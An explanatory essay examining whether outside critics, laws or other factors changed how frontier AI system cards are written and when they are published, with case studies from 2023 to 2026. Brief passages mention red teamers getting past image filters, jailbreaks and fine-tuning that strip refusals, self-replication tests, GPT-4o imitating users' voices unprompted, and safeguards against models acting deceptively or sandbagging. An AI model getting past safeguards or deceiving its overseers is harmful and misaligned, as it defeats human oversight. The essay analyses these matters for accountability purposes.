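# Whether outside scrutiny has changed how frontier AI system cards are written

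## What is a system card, and how could one tell that critics changed it?

A system card is a published report in which an AI developer describes what a new model can do, what harm it could cause, how the company tested it and why the company decided to release it. Some developers call this kind of document a "model card". The cards that attract the most attention cover frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Outsiders rarely get to inspect such a model before its release, so they rely heavily on the card.

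Since 2023, people outside the companies have read these reports closely and published their complaints. They include journalists, bloggers, people at watchdog groups and universities, and members of organisations that developers bring in to test models. The cards have changed over the same years, but other things have changed too, so it takes some care to work out what effect the critics had.

### What a card contains

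OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023 alongside the language model GPT-4, is a good early example. The card covers twelve areas of risk, including hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods), hateful content, weapons, cyberattacks and economic effects. OpenAI studied both "GPT-4-early", which could follow instructions but had few safety measures, and "GPT-4-launch", the version for the public. The card includes both versions' answers to the same harmful requests so that readers can compare them.

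GPT-4-launch scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at not making up facts about the world, and 29 points higher at not adding to a text it was given to work from. More than 50 outside experts also took part in red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and look for ways to make a system fail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet.

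The card also describes mitigations, the measures OpenAI took to reduce harmful output. The company removed some material from the training data, trained the model to refuse certain requests, and built classifiers (programs that sort text automatically) to help catch misuse. It also called the card incomplete and acknowledged that it had picked the printed examples by hand and that its experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries.

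### Where the format came from

The idea of a standard report on a model is older than the system card, and the report first proposed was much shorter. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written for a January 2019 conference, proposed that anyone who releases a machine-learning model should attach a one- to two-page record. The paper was mainly concerned with bias. Researchers had found that commercial face-analysis software made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, and such faults had come to light only once the products were in use.

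The proposed card had nine sections: basic details of the model, its intended use, the factors that might affect its performance, the metrics, the evaluation data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Developers were to break down the results by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and sex together, so that a good average could not hide poor performance for some people. One of the two worked examples was a card for a classifier that scores how toxic a comment is. Some users had noticed that the classifier's first version did badly on comments with words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The fifth version treated these comments more evenly. The founding paper therefore includes a case of outsiders finding a fault and a developer fixing it, but the developer changed the model rather than its documentation.

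The name "system card" came a little later. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) is a blog post about the software that ranks posts on Instagram. Such a product combines several models with ordinary software, and often with human reviewers, so a card for one model describes only part of it. The technical paper behind the post, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), proposes an overview of a system's components, how they interact and the data they use. Meta hoped non-experts could follow the overview.

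OpenAI's first document of this kind, also from 2022, covered the image generator DALL·E 2. Its name varied. A 2022 news report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database (a public archive of reports on AI failures), calls it the "Risks and Limitations" document, while OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) links to it as a system card. The DALL·E 2 document's opening lines, also reproduced in the database, offer "initial findings" on risks and mitigations during a preview of the product. OpenAI later produced cards for GPT-4, GPT-4 with vision, DALL·E 3, GPT-4o and o1, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

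In a footnote to the GPT-4 card, OpenAI credited both model cards and system cards as its inspiration. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which reprints the card, cites both the model card paper and Meta's post. The card differed from both earlier formats in that it was mostly about danger, while they had dealt with fairness or with how a product works. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *GPT-4* put its length at 60 pages. "System" now meant the model together with the company's use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

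No authority fixes what a system card must contain, so developers have since taken the format in different directions. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five models from that year. Google's document for Gemini 3 has detailed sections on training data and architecture, while Meta's for Llama 4 covers the environmental footprint. OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests of the five, and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 assessed the model's own welfare. These differences make it difficult to compare companies, because a subject missing from one card may be something that company never meant its cards to cover.

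### Who writes the cards, and who reads them

Staff from more than one team at the company write the cards. Mamirov and colleagues describe engineers who care most about performance, safety teams who assess risk, and communications staff who manage what the public hears. Because their priorities differ, a claim that "the developer" listened to critics or hid from them may not be true of every team. For example, a safety researcher may have wanted to publish a table that a colleague in communications wanted to cut.

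Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for a wide readership, including engineers choosing a model, policymakers, and members of the public affected by a model's decisions. They warned that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and that in the near future no standard format was likely to prevent misleading presentation, whether deliberate or not. They suggested outside audits as a complement.

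Most critics work from what the developer has published and from the product itself. In a modest example, the LessWrong commenter went through part of the GPT-4 card in the release discussion and picked out the ARC test as a good sign of cooperation between organisations. A smaller number of outsiders get early access to a model, or see unpublished material, on terms the developer has agreed to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that both groups work under constraints. Readers of public documents can rarely find out exactly how a test was run, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. Reviewers with private access depend on a developer who can influence when they work, what they examine and what they may publish.

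### Two accounts of what criticism did

On the absorption account, developers took up the critics' demands, so readers learn more from later cards. A company has reasons to do this. Ahmad and colleagues, who write for OpenAI, argue that independent experts strengthen trust in a risk assessment by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. Customers and officials who trust the assessment will be more comfortable with the model. Some critics also know more about a narrow subject than anyone on the staff, and their advice is free.

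Under the defensive account, companies respond to the same criticism by protecting themselves. Any weakness that a developer reports can turn up in a headline or a lawsuit, and critics can attack a paragraph in the card more easily than one the company deleted. A cautious company might therefore make the card longer, qualify its claims and leave out awkward results. Meta gave a respectable reason for restraint in 2022, when it warned that too much detail about a system could help attackers reverse-engineer it. That may well be true, but it also suits a company that would rather not publish, and outsiders usually can't tell which motive is at work.

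The two accounts make different predictions, though for some features the difference is subtle. For example, both allow for longer cards and more hedges (wordings that weaken a claim).

| Feature of later cards | If developers absorbed criticism | If developers turned defensive |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The card comes out with the model | The card comes late, when attention has moved on |
| Test reporting | Methods, numbers and bad results, in enough detail to check | Headline results without the conditions behind them |
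| External sections | Evaluators choose their questions and publish unwelcome answers | Evaluators appear by name, but the developer controls scope and wording |
| Length | New evidence accounts for the growth | Background and repetition account for the growth |
| Wording | Each hedge names a particular uncertainty | Hedges are general and would fit almost any result |
| Omissions | Few, and the developer explains them | Unexplained, and mostly on embarrassing subjects |

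Judging whether critics changed the wording of system cards requires a baseline. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself, and it called that first major card incomplete before critics had seen it. Caution in a later card is therefore not evidence of a response to criticism, though an increase in caution, or a different kind of caution, might be.

Both accounts can also be true of the same company, and even of the same card. People with a deadline put their effort where they expect readers to look. Of the twelve risk areas in the GPT-4 card, weapons are a subject that specialists examine line by line, while economic effects have a less organised audience. A later card could easily have twice the detail on weapons and nothing on the economy, and a single transparency score for the whole document would hide both the gain and the loss. It is more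 informative to go through the cards feature by feature and ask whether anyone had been pressing for each one.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose that a later card contains something that critics had asked for. Four grades of evidence bear on whether they caused it.

The most direct evidence is a statement by the developer. Meta has made something close to one. It wrote that it chose system cards after consulting outside experts and that their comments helped settle the approach, though this was advice Meta had invited, which is milder than criticism. Such statements deserve weight because a company knows its own reasons better than anyone, but they are also easy to make and make the company look responsive. A developer will readily announce that it added a section because readers asked for it, but hardly any would announce that it cut a section because readers had criticized the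 previous version. We can therefore infer very little from the lack of such admissions about whether the defensive account is right.

The next best evidence is a close match between the change and a specific request. How strong this evidence is depends on how unusual the request was. Nearly any addition would fit a request for "more transparency", but coincidence is much less likely if critics ask how many attempts the model had at each task in a particular test and the next card gives that number. Suppose a change had a 60% chance of appearing after the request and would have had a 50% chance without it. The request made the change only 1.2 times as likely, so seeing the change is weak evidence that the critics had influence. If the chance without the request was 5%, the change was 12 times as likely with it, and the evidence is much stronger.

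Timing is weaker evidence. A change that comes a month after a request is more suggestive than one that comes two years later, but developers release models so often, and critics publish so much, that nearly every change comes soon after some complaint. Comparing dates can also miss a real effect of outside scrutiny, because a company that expects an awkward question may answer it before anyone asks.

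The last grade is a comparison. If criticism caused the change, the change should be missing where nobody asked for it, either in other developers' cards or in parts of the same card that drew no complaints. Comparison comes closest to showing what would have happened without the critics, but it is the hardest to arrange because developers who escape criticism tend to differ from the others in size, fame and what their models can do.

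An episode from before GPT-4 shows how the grades work together, though it concerns the testing that a card reports more than the card itself. In 2021 a reporter asked Sandhini Agarwal, a researcher on OpenAI's policy team, whether it made sense for scholars to be probing GPT-3, a language model, for bias while some companies were already using it commercially. Agarwal said that this was "a good thing for us to think about" and that perhaps the two should not happen in parallel for future models. The reporter's article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, says that OpenAI did handle the release of DALL·E 2 differently. Ahmad and colleagues write that the company's outside red teaming of frontier models began with that launch. They report that the testers found a way past the filters against sexual images and that OpenAI strengthened the filters before deployment.

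This is a relatively good case for the critics. The reporter raised a specific point, a member of staff partly conceded it, and a matching change followed within about a year. But Agarwal's answer may equally mean that people at OpenAI were already thinking along those lines, and she later co-wrote the company's paper in favour of outside red teaming. An image generator also raised problems that a text model did not. The episode involves only one developer, so it offers no comparison. Criticism probably helped, but a stronger claim would be hard to defend.

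### What else could have changed the cards

More capable models need more tests, whether or not critics ask for them. Ahmad and colleagues report that when outside testers tried GPT-4o's speech feature, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A card for a text-only model could not have contained that finding. A model's capabilities can also make a test less relevant. OpenAI did not concentrate on self-replication when it tested DALL·E 3, because it judged that an image generator makes no meaningful difference to that risk. That is an ordinary reason to leave out a test, but a reader who saw the test in the GPT-4 card and found it missing from the DALL·E 3 card within seven months might suspect a retreat.

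New laws could also explain a change, since a legal duty can move every developer at once, including those nobody had criticised. But developers' practices can also shape the rules. A 2023 US executive order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidelines for red teaming, and Ahmad and colleagues say that practices at companies such as OpenAI partly informed the guidelines. A rule may therefore require what some developers were already doing. Critics may also have campaigned for the rule, in which case they deserve some indirect credit.

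Imitation could also explain a change, because once one company has published a certain kind of section, its rivals look bad without one. OpenAI's footnote about model cards and system cards is clear evidence that developers borrow from each other's documents, in this case the format itself. Competition can also lead companies to leave things out. Mamirov and colleagues note that good documentation takes people and time, that companies in a hurry treat it as secondary, and that detail about training methods or data can give away an advantage. Omissions made for these reasons would look exactly like the ones the defensive account predicts, even though critics had nothing to do with them.

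Finally, some people inside the companies wanted the changes anyway. "Model Cards for Model Reporting", which proposed the model card, lists Google addresses for eight of its nine authors, so the format began with a developer's own staff. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI called for more robust evaluations of the risks it described. If a later OpenAI card has better evaluations, outside critics who had asked for them were repeating what the company had already said in print. Internal and outside pressure may also combine. A researcher who has argued for a new section for a year may win the argument in the week that an outsider complains about its absence, and it would be odd to give either of them all the credit.

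### An invented example

In an invented example with two companies, critics ask developer A to add ten things missing from its system card. A's next card includes six of them. On its own, that looks like a 60% success rate.

Developer B's earlier card lacked the same ten things, but nobody has ever sent B a request. Its next card includes four of the ten. Something other than requests must have caused those changes, perhaps a new law or a more capable model, and it presumably caused four of A's six changes too. By this comparison, criticism accounts for the other two.

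The estimate of two changes is too low if B also read A's critics, which is likely enough when the criticism is public. If one of B's four changes came from reading that criticism, B would have met only three requests without it, and the better estimate for A is 6 − 3 = 3. The original comparison would also have counted a change that criticism caused at B as evidence against criticism having an effect.

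The estimate can be too high as well. A may have more safety staff than B, or a more powerful model that needed more tests, and then part of the gap between them has nothing to do with critics. It also matters where B started. Change the story so that B's earlier card already met three of the ten. B has then added only one thing while A has added six, and a comparison of additions gives 6 − 1 = 5. (Even that is not quite fair, since B had fewer gaps left to fill.)

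The sum also doesn't show which requests succeeded. If three of the requests in the original story appear in both new cards, then A has met three that B did not, and B has met one that A did not. The difference is still two, but the critics may have influenced any of the three that only A met. Narrowing these down would require looking at how unusual each request was and what A said about it.

With numbers this small, the result could well be due to chance. The two new cards together contain ten of a possible twenty items. If those ten were split at random, A would have six or more about a third of the time. Even this calculation treats the requests as independent, when a single new set of tests might satisfy three of them at once.

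## Do cards now appear when the model does, and is that owed to critics or to law?

Publication dates are the easiest feature of system cards to check. In the first half of 2025, several developers released a prominent model weeks before its card, or with no card at all. Since August 2025, Google and OpenAI have usually published the card on the day of release, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has done so only some of the time. Much of the improvement came before California's law on the subject took effect, though Google's came after the companies knew the law was coming.

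OpenAI published its GPT-4 card alongside the model in 2023, so critics who called for same-day publication in 2025 were asking developers to return to an existing practice.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing a card. It labelled the model "Experimental" and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compares this omission with three voluntary pledges. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies promised to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art, including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. In October 2023, Google committed to a G7 code of conduct that also asks for public reporting. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety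 Commitments, which include a promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing a model's risks.

The passages critics quoted from these pledges give no deadline for publication, so the charge of lateness is harder to prove. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing from a campaign group, argues that Google violated only "the spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. It reserves "explicitly violated" for the promise to explain the involvement of governments.

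On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because this was an "experimental" release. According to TIME, she said that Google used such releases to put a model out in a limited way and gather feedback, and that it would publish a card at the production launch. But Google had already offered the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, so the release exposed the public to roughly the same risks as a launch.

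The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On the same day Google released a "Preview" version, which PauseAI describes as essentially the same model. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six pages in the card and TIME counted eight, but both found little in it about safety tests. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and noticed that it lacked results from attempts to make the model give dangerous answers, such as instructions for bioweapons. He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety testing or had finished but now held results back until a model reached all users.

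On 28 April, after readers had waited 34 days for results on dangerous capabilities, Google updated the card with what TIME describes as a 17-page document on specific evaluations. The 9 May version, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), contains detailed scores. On one set of hacking tasks, for example, the March model solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. The model reached none of the "critical capability levels", the thresholds in Google's safety framework, but it did reach an alert threshold, set well below the critical level, for helping people carry out cyberattacks. Google wrote that it was putting a response plan in place, with more frequent testing and faster work on mitigations. A finding like this makes the delay matter, because people had been using the model for a month before they could read about it.

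The May card also bears on Bankston's suspicion. In it Google explained that its evaluations of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, "gave us confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach" the critical levels. Google sets its alert thresholds low enough to leave a margin of safety, then assumes that if a model stays under them, any model developed before the next regular round of tests will still fall short of the critical levels. Under this method a company could release a model before testing it for dangerous capabilities, which is what Bankston suspected Google of doing. The card does not say when the tests were run, so he may have been wrong about what happened. Gemini 2.5 did stay below the critical levels, as Google had assumed, though it used up some of the margin.

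Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a longer technical report on the whole model family, followed in June. PauseAI complained that none of the documents up to that point named the outside testers or stated whether any government was among them.

On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter from 60 UK parliamentarians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The letter asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set timeline for all future releases, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with the dates of their tests (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

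Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". But it acknowledged to TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, only after the release. It also named three other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. In April, journalists had asked about AISI's involvement and got no answer, so renewed pressure probably led Google to disclose some information, although it did so to a magazine and not in a card.

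The letter cannot have caused the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, which was already four months old. Earlier criticism might have, but the 16 April date also fits Doshi's account, in which a card would follow once the model left its experimental stage. The 28 April update is better evidence that critics had some influence. On 17 April Fortune had reported that Google planned to publish a more detailed technical report when the final version of the model family became fully available. Bankston complained about the missing safety results at about the same time, and Google published many of them within two weeks, well before the technical report. Google seems unlikely to have designed and run all those tests in so short a time, so if the critics had an effect, it was probably on when Google published the results.

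### The other disputes of 2025

OpenAI had also published a system card late, shortly before Google did. It released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the card 22 days later, according to TIME. The company said it had done rigorous safety testing before the launch. As with Gemini, that may be true, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to rely on the tool before the card is published.

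In April OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before they answer, scored higher on many benchmarks. If a company has tested a stronger model and found it safe enough to release, a weaker one is less likely to bring new dangers, though it may still be better at one dangerous task. Kahn and Nolan also point out that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose safety evaluation had found certain risks below the company's threshold for withholding it. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold.

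Critics of Meta's Llama 4, released that spring, had a different complaint. Meta published the card soon enough for them to discuss it in early April, but they found it thin. Kahn and Nolan compared its length and detail with those of Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A rule that only set a publication date would not have addressed this complaint.

The longest delay was at xAI. Musk presented Grok 4 in a livestream late on 9 July (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025). Eight days later, Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025) that there was still no system card.

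The card's exact release date is uncertain. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", 42 days after the launch, but TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had not released a safety report for Grok 4. Either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it after the date printed on it. "Last updated" could also mean that an earlier version existed, but TIME's report makes this less likely. The best estimate of the gap between launch and publication is 42 days, though it may be longer.

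Press criticism also came before xAI's first model card, but it may have had less to do with the card's timing than it appears. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical blog post by ailabwatch, says that xAI "finally published" the card and its Risk Management Framework at the same time. The card relies on that framework to define the risks it covers, so xAI may have been waiting for the framework to be ready.

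### Later releases

The table below covers Google, OpenAI and xAI from these disputes into 2026. xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026 in connection with its acquisition by SpaceX (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026).

Google's card dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists the day the company published or last updated each card. A card may have first appeared before its listed date, but not after it, so a card dated the day of the model's release was out by then. The release date of Gemini 3.5 Flash comes from *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps records on AI models. The page's comparison table also confirms the release dates of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

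The dates for xAI's cards are those printed on the cards themselves. The release date of Grok 4.1 comes from Longterm Wiki, which reproduces the company's news page. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and SiliconANGLE reported the launch of Grok 4.6 on 12 August.

| Model | Release | Card | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days later | 22 |
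| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | No card |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | 0 or 1 |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42, perhaps more |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| xAI Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 0 |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
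| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | Early February 2026 | With the model | 0 |
| xAI Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | 49 from the beta |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0 |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | By 13 October 2026 | 13 at most |

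The table probably exaggerates the improvement, because most of the early rows were included after somebody complained about them, while the later rows are simply each company's notable releases. Even in early 2025, OpenAI could evidently publish promptly when it considered a model important enough. Its report on o3 and o4-mini came out by the day after the launch, in the same month that the company refused to write one for GPT-4.1.

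The row for Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, may overstate the delay. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) and Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) report that Google announced the model on 30 September and restricted access at first. The card may have come out that day and been updated two weeks later, so the row is not evidence of a new delay.

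Grok 4.20 raises the question the parliamentarians had asked about Gemini, which is when a release begins. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April. *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet*, an unsigned article and a weak source, dates the start of the beta to 17 February. If that date is right, people used the model for 49 days without a card. This counts as a delay only if the beta counts as the release, and a company may reasonably regard a beta as unfinished.

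The gap between launch and card is better documented for Grok 4.5. Park (2026) noted at launch that there was no card, in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, an article on a minor news site. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated six days after Axios reported the launch. The model had not yet reached the company's consumer apps, but programmers could already use it through several channels.

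SpaceXAI published its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on the day it released the model. The card's changelog shows that five days later the company corrected results on four tests, including one of hacking and one of how the model handles requests about self-harm. Deadlines make such errors more likely. It still seems better for readers to get a card with a few wrong figures on the first day, and a dated list of corrections afterwards, than to wait six weeks for a more accurate one.

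### Did Gemini 3.5 have a safety report?

The claim that by mid-2026 Gemini 3.5 had nothing comparable to the safety report for Gemini 3 is partly right. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google published both a card and a separate report under its safety framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes itself as having "more essential information" than the company's earlier cards. In the separate report, the company explains, among other things, how it identified scenarios in which the model might help someone cause mass harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

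On its frontier safety page, Google offers "the full results from our evaluations and mitigation plans". In July 2026 Google DeepMind listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report there. So Gemini 3.5 Flash seems to have had no separate report, though it had a card from the day of release.

That card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the training data, known limitations and safety policies. For the most severe risks, it relies on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not reached any critical capability level. Google judged that 3.5 Flash was also unlikely to reach one because it had no meaningful new capabilities in these areas. Google still ran additional cybersecurity tests, because earlier models in the series had reached the alert threshold, and found that 3.5 Flash stayed below the critical level.

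Reusing results is sensible if the two models are similar, and the reasoning resembles OpenAI's case for not writing a GPT-4.1 report. Google's version is easier to check, since Google names the stronger model, links to its card and reports some new tests. But although the card came out on time, much of its evidence is about an older model, so the reader still has to accept Google's judgement that the differences don't matter.

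### What the law requires

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. In the report, large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may put all this in a system card. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

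The Act's definitions affect two of the excuses from 2025. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a developer can't exempt a model merely because another of its models scores higher, which was OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 might have fallen below the cutoff, in which case the Act would not have required a report anyway. The Act less clearly rules out the "experimental" excuse, because it doesn't count making a model available primarily for development or evaluation as deployment. A company could try to fit a public beta into that exception, though this would be hard to justify if the beta had millions of users.

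The European Union's rules started earlier but focus less on informing the public. Duties for new general-purpose models under its AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published that July. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models by the time they place it on the market. They have to publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore follow the Code and still publish its card late, if the AI Office had received the full report.

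New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer had obligations under it on any of the dates in the table. Companies can prepare for a law before it applies, but they had less reason to prepare for this one because California's law already covered the same large developers.

### Critics or law?

OpenAI published system cards alongside GPT-4 in 2023, o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, and GPT-5 that August, all before California's governor signed SB 53. Among the cards it chose to write, only the one for Deep Research was late. Criticism may have discouraged another such delay, but the company's own habit explains most of its timing.

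Google's change is larger, but its timing makes the cause hard to identify. Gemini 3 Pro and its card appeared 81 days after the parliamentarians' letter, 50 days after SB 53 became law and 44 days before the law took effect. A company that expected a legal duty in January might well have adjusted its procedures by November. The change also matches both what the parliamentarians requested and what the law requires, so its content doesn't show which prompted it.

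It is still reasonable to think critics contributed. Google published additional safety results in April 2025, shortly after complaints, sooner than its stated plan and five months before SB 53 was signed. The law can explain why Google would keep publishing on time in 2026, but it doesn't explain that first step well. It is also possible that Google considered the missing card a mistake and would have been prompt the next time without any letter.

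At xAI, the law's influence is easier to see in the documents than in their dates, because the company itself links its framework to the law. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December 2025, states in its opening paragraphs that it complies with the California Act, which took effect two days later. The Grok 4.20 card then used this framework to assess dangerous capabilities, whereas the previous card, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), had cited the older Risk Management Framework.

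xAI published its Grok 4.1 card on time in November 2025, before the legal duty to publish took effect in January 2026. After that, it was late with the cards for Grok 4.20, at least by the beta date, and Grok 4.5. This does not prove that xAI broke the law, since it could have published the required information outside the card, and it might argue that a beta is not a deployment. But if the duty had been the main cause of punctuality, one would expect the late cards to come before January 2026 and the prompt ones after it.

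Criticism alone also can't explain xAI's record. Journalists and bloggers had complained about Grok 4 as loudly as others had about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google then published cards promptly for three consecutive releases in the table, while xAI was prompt with one release, late with the next two, and prompt with the fourth. The companies differ in too many ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but it suggests that outside pressure works only when someone inside the company holds the release until the card is ready.

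### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 also gave critics the prospect, which they had lacked in 2025, of a state penalising a company for breaking its own promises. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to use the law within six weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute, which concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February. The card was on time, but the group alleged that OpenAI had not done what its safety framework required before it released the model.

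OpenAI had classified the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires special safeguards for such a model, meant to stop it from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place before the release, and that this violated SB 53 because the law makes a developer's published framework binding.

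OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It had written in the card that the additional safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the card to clarify what it meant.

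The dispute is partly about what the framework meant before the card came out. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and said the text did not look ambiguous to him. If he is right, OpenAI used the card to change a commitment that it should have amended openly beforehand. Even if OpenAI is right, it was still wrong to leave an important condition unclear until a model triggered it. The Midas Project argued that, in either case, the company should have cleared up any confusion before the release.

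The other question is whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal experts. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. This makes OpenAI's confidence harder to accept without seeing what threshold it used. It doesn't show that the new model passed that threshold, since a model can lead a benchmark and still fail at long tasks.

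California's Attorney General, whose office enforces SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fines could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious a violation was and how long it lasted, although the embarrassment might matter more to a company of OpenAI's size. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 sets a low floor because developers can choose their own safety plans and change them as needed, as long as they follow the plans and are honest about them.

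That freedom gives developers another reason to be defensive, since a precise promise in a framework is easier to break than a loose one. The Midas Project had a much stronger case because OpenAI had put its interpretation in the card. A cautious lawyer who read about the dispute might advise the next developer to promise less and to publish on the day of release, as the law requires.

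## Have critics' requests about the safety tests been met?

Since 2024, outside researchers have asked developers for specific changes in how they report safety tests, and later cards meet some of these requests in part. In most of these cases, though, at least one developer had adopted the practice before the critics published their request. By autumn 2026, there had been almost no progress on two other requests, one for better tests of a model's autonomy and one for a way to check that a card describes the model people are using.

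### Results before and after mitigations

A developer can test a model before or after adding refusals and filters. The earlier test estimates what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards, while the later one estimates what an ordinary user could get out of the product. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, asked companies to publish both results.

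Either result can mislead without the other, as an invented example shows. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 requests for dangerous help. The model as shipped gives useful help 50 times (5%), and a version that never refuses gives it 600 times (60%). A reader who sees only the 5% may conclude that the model has little dangerous knowledge. But if someone finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) that works on 80% of requests, the success rate rises to about 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% = 49%. A reader who sees only the 60% may wrongly think the public can get dangerous help more often than not, and can't tell whether the safeguards work.

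Suppose a second model gives useful help 5% of the time as shipped and 6% without refusals. The two models look identical to anyone who sees only the results as shipped. The second model's safeguards do very little because the model can rarely give useful help even without them. If thieves stole both models and removed the refusals, the first would give them useful help ten times as often.

Theft is one of several ways around the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues also point to services that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data). They write that Google let customers do this with Gemini 1.5 without restricting the data, so customers could easily train the refusals away.

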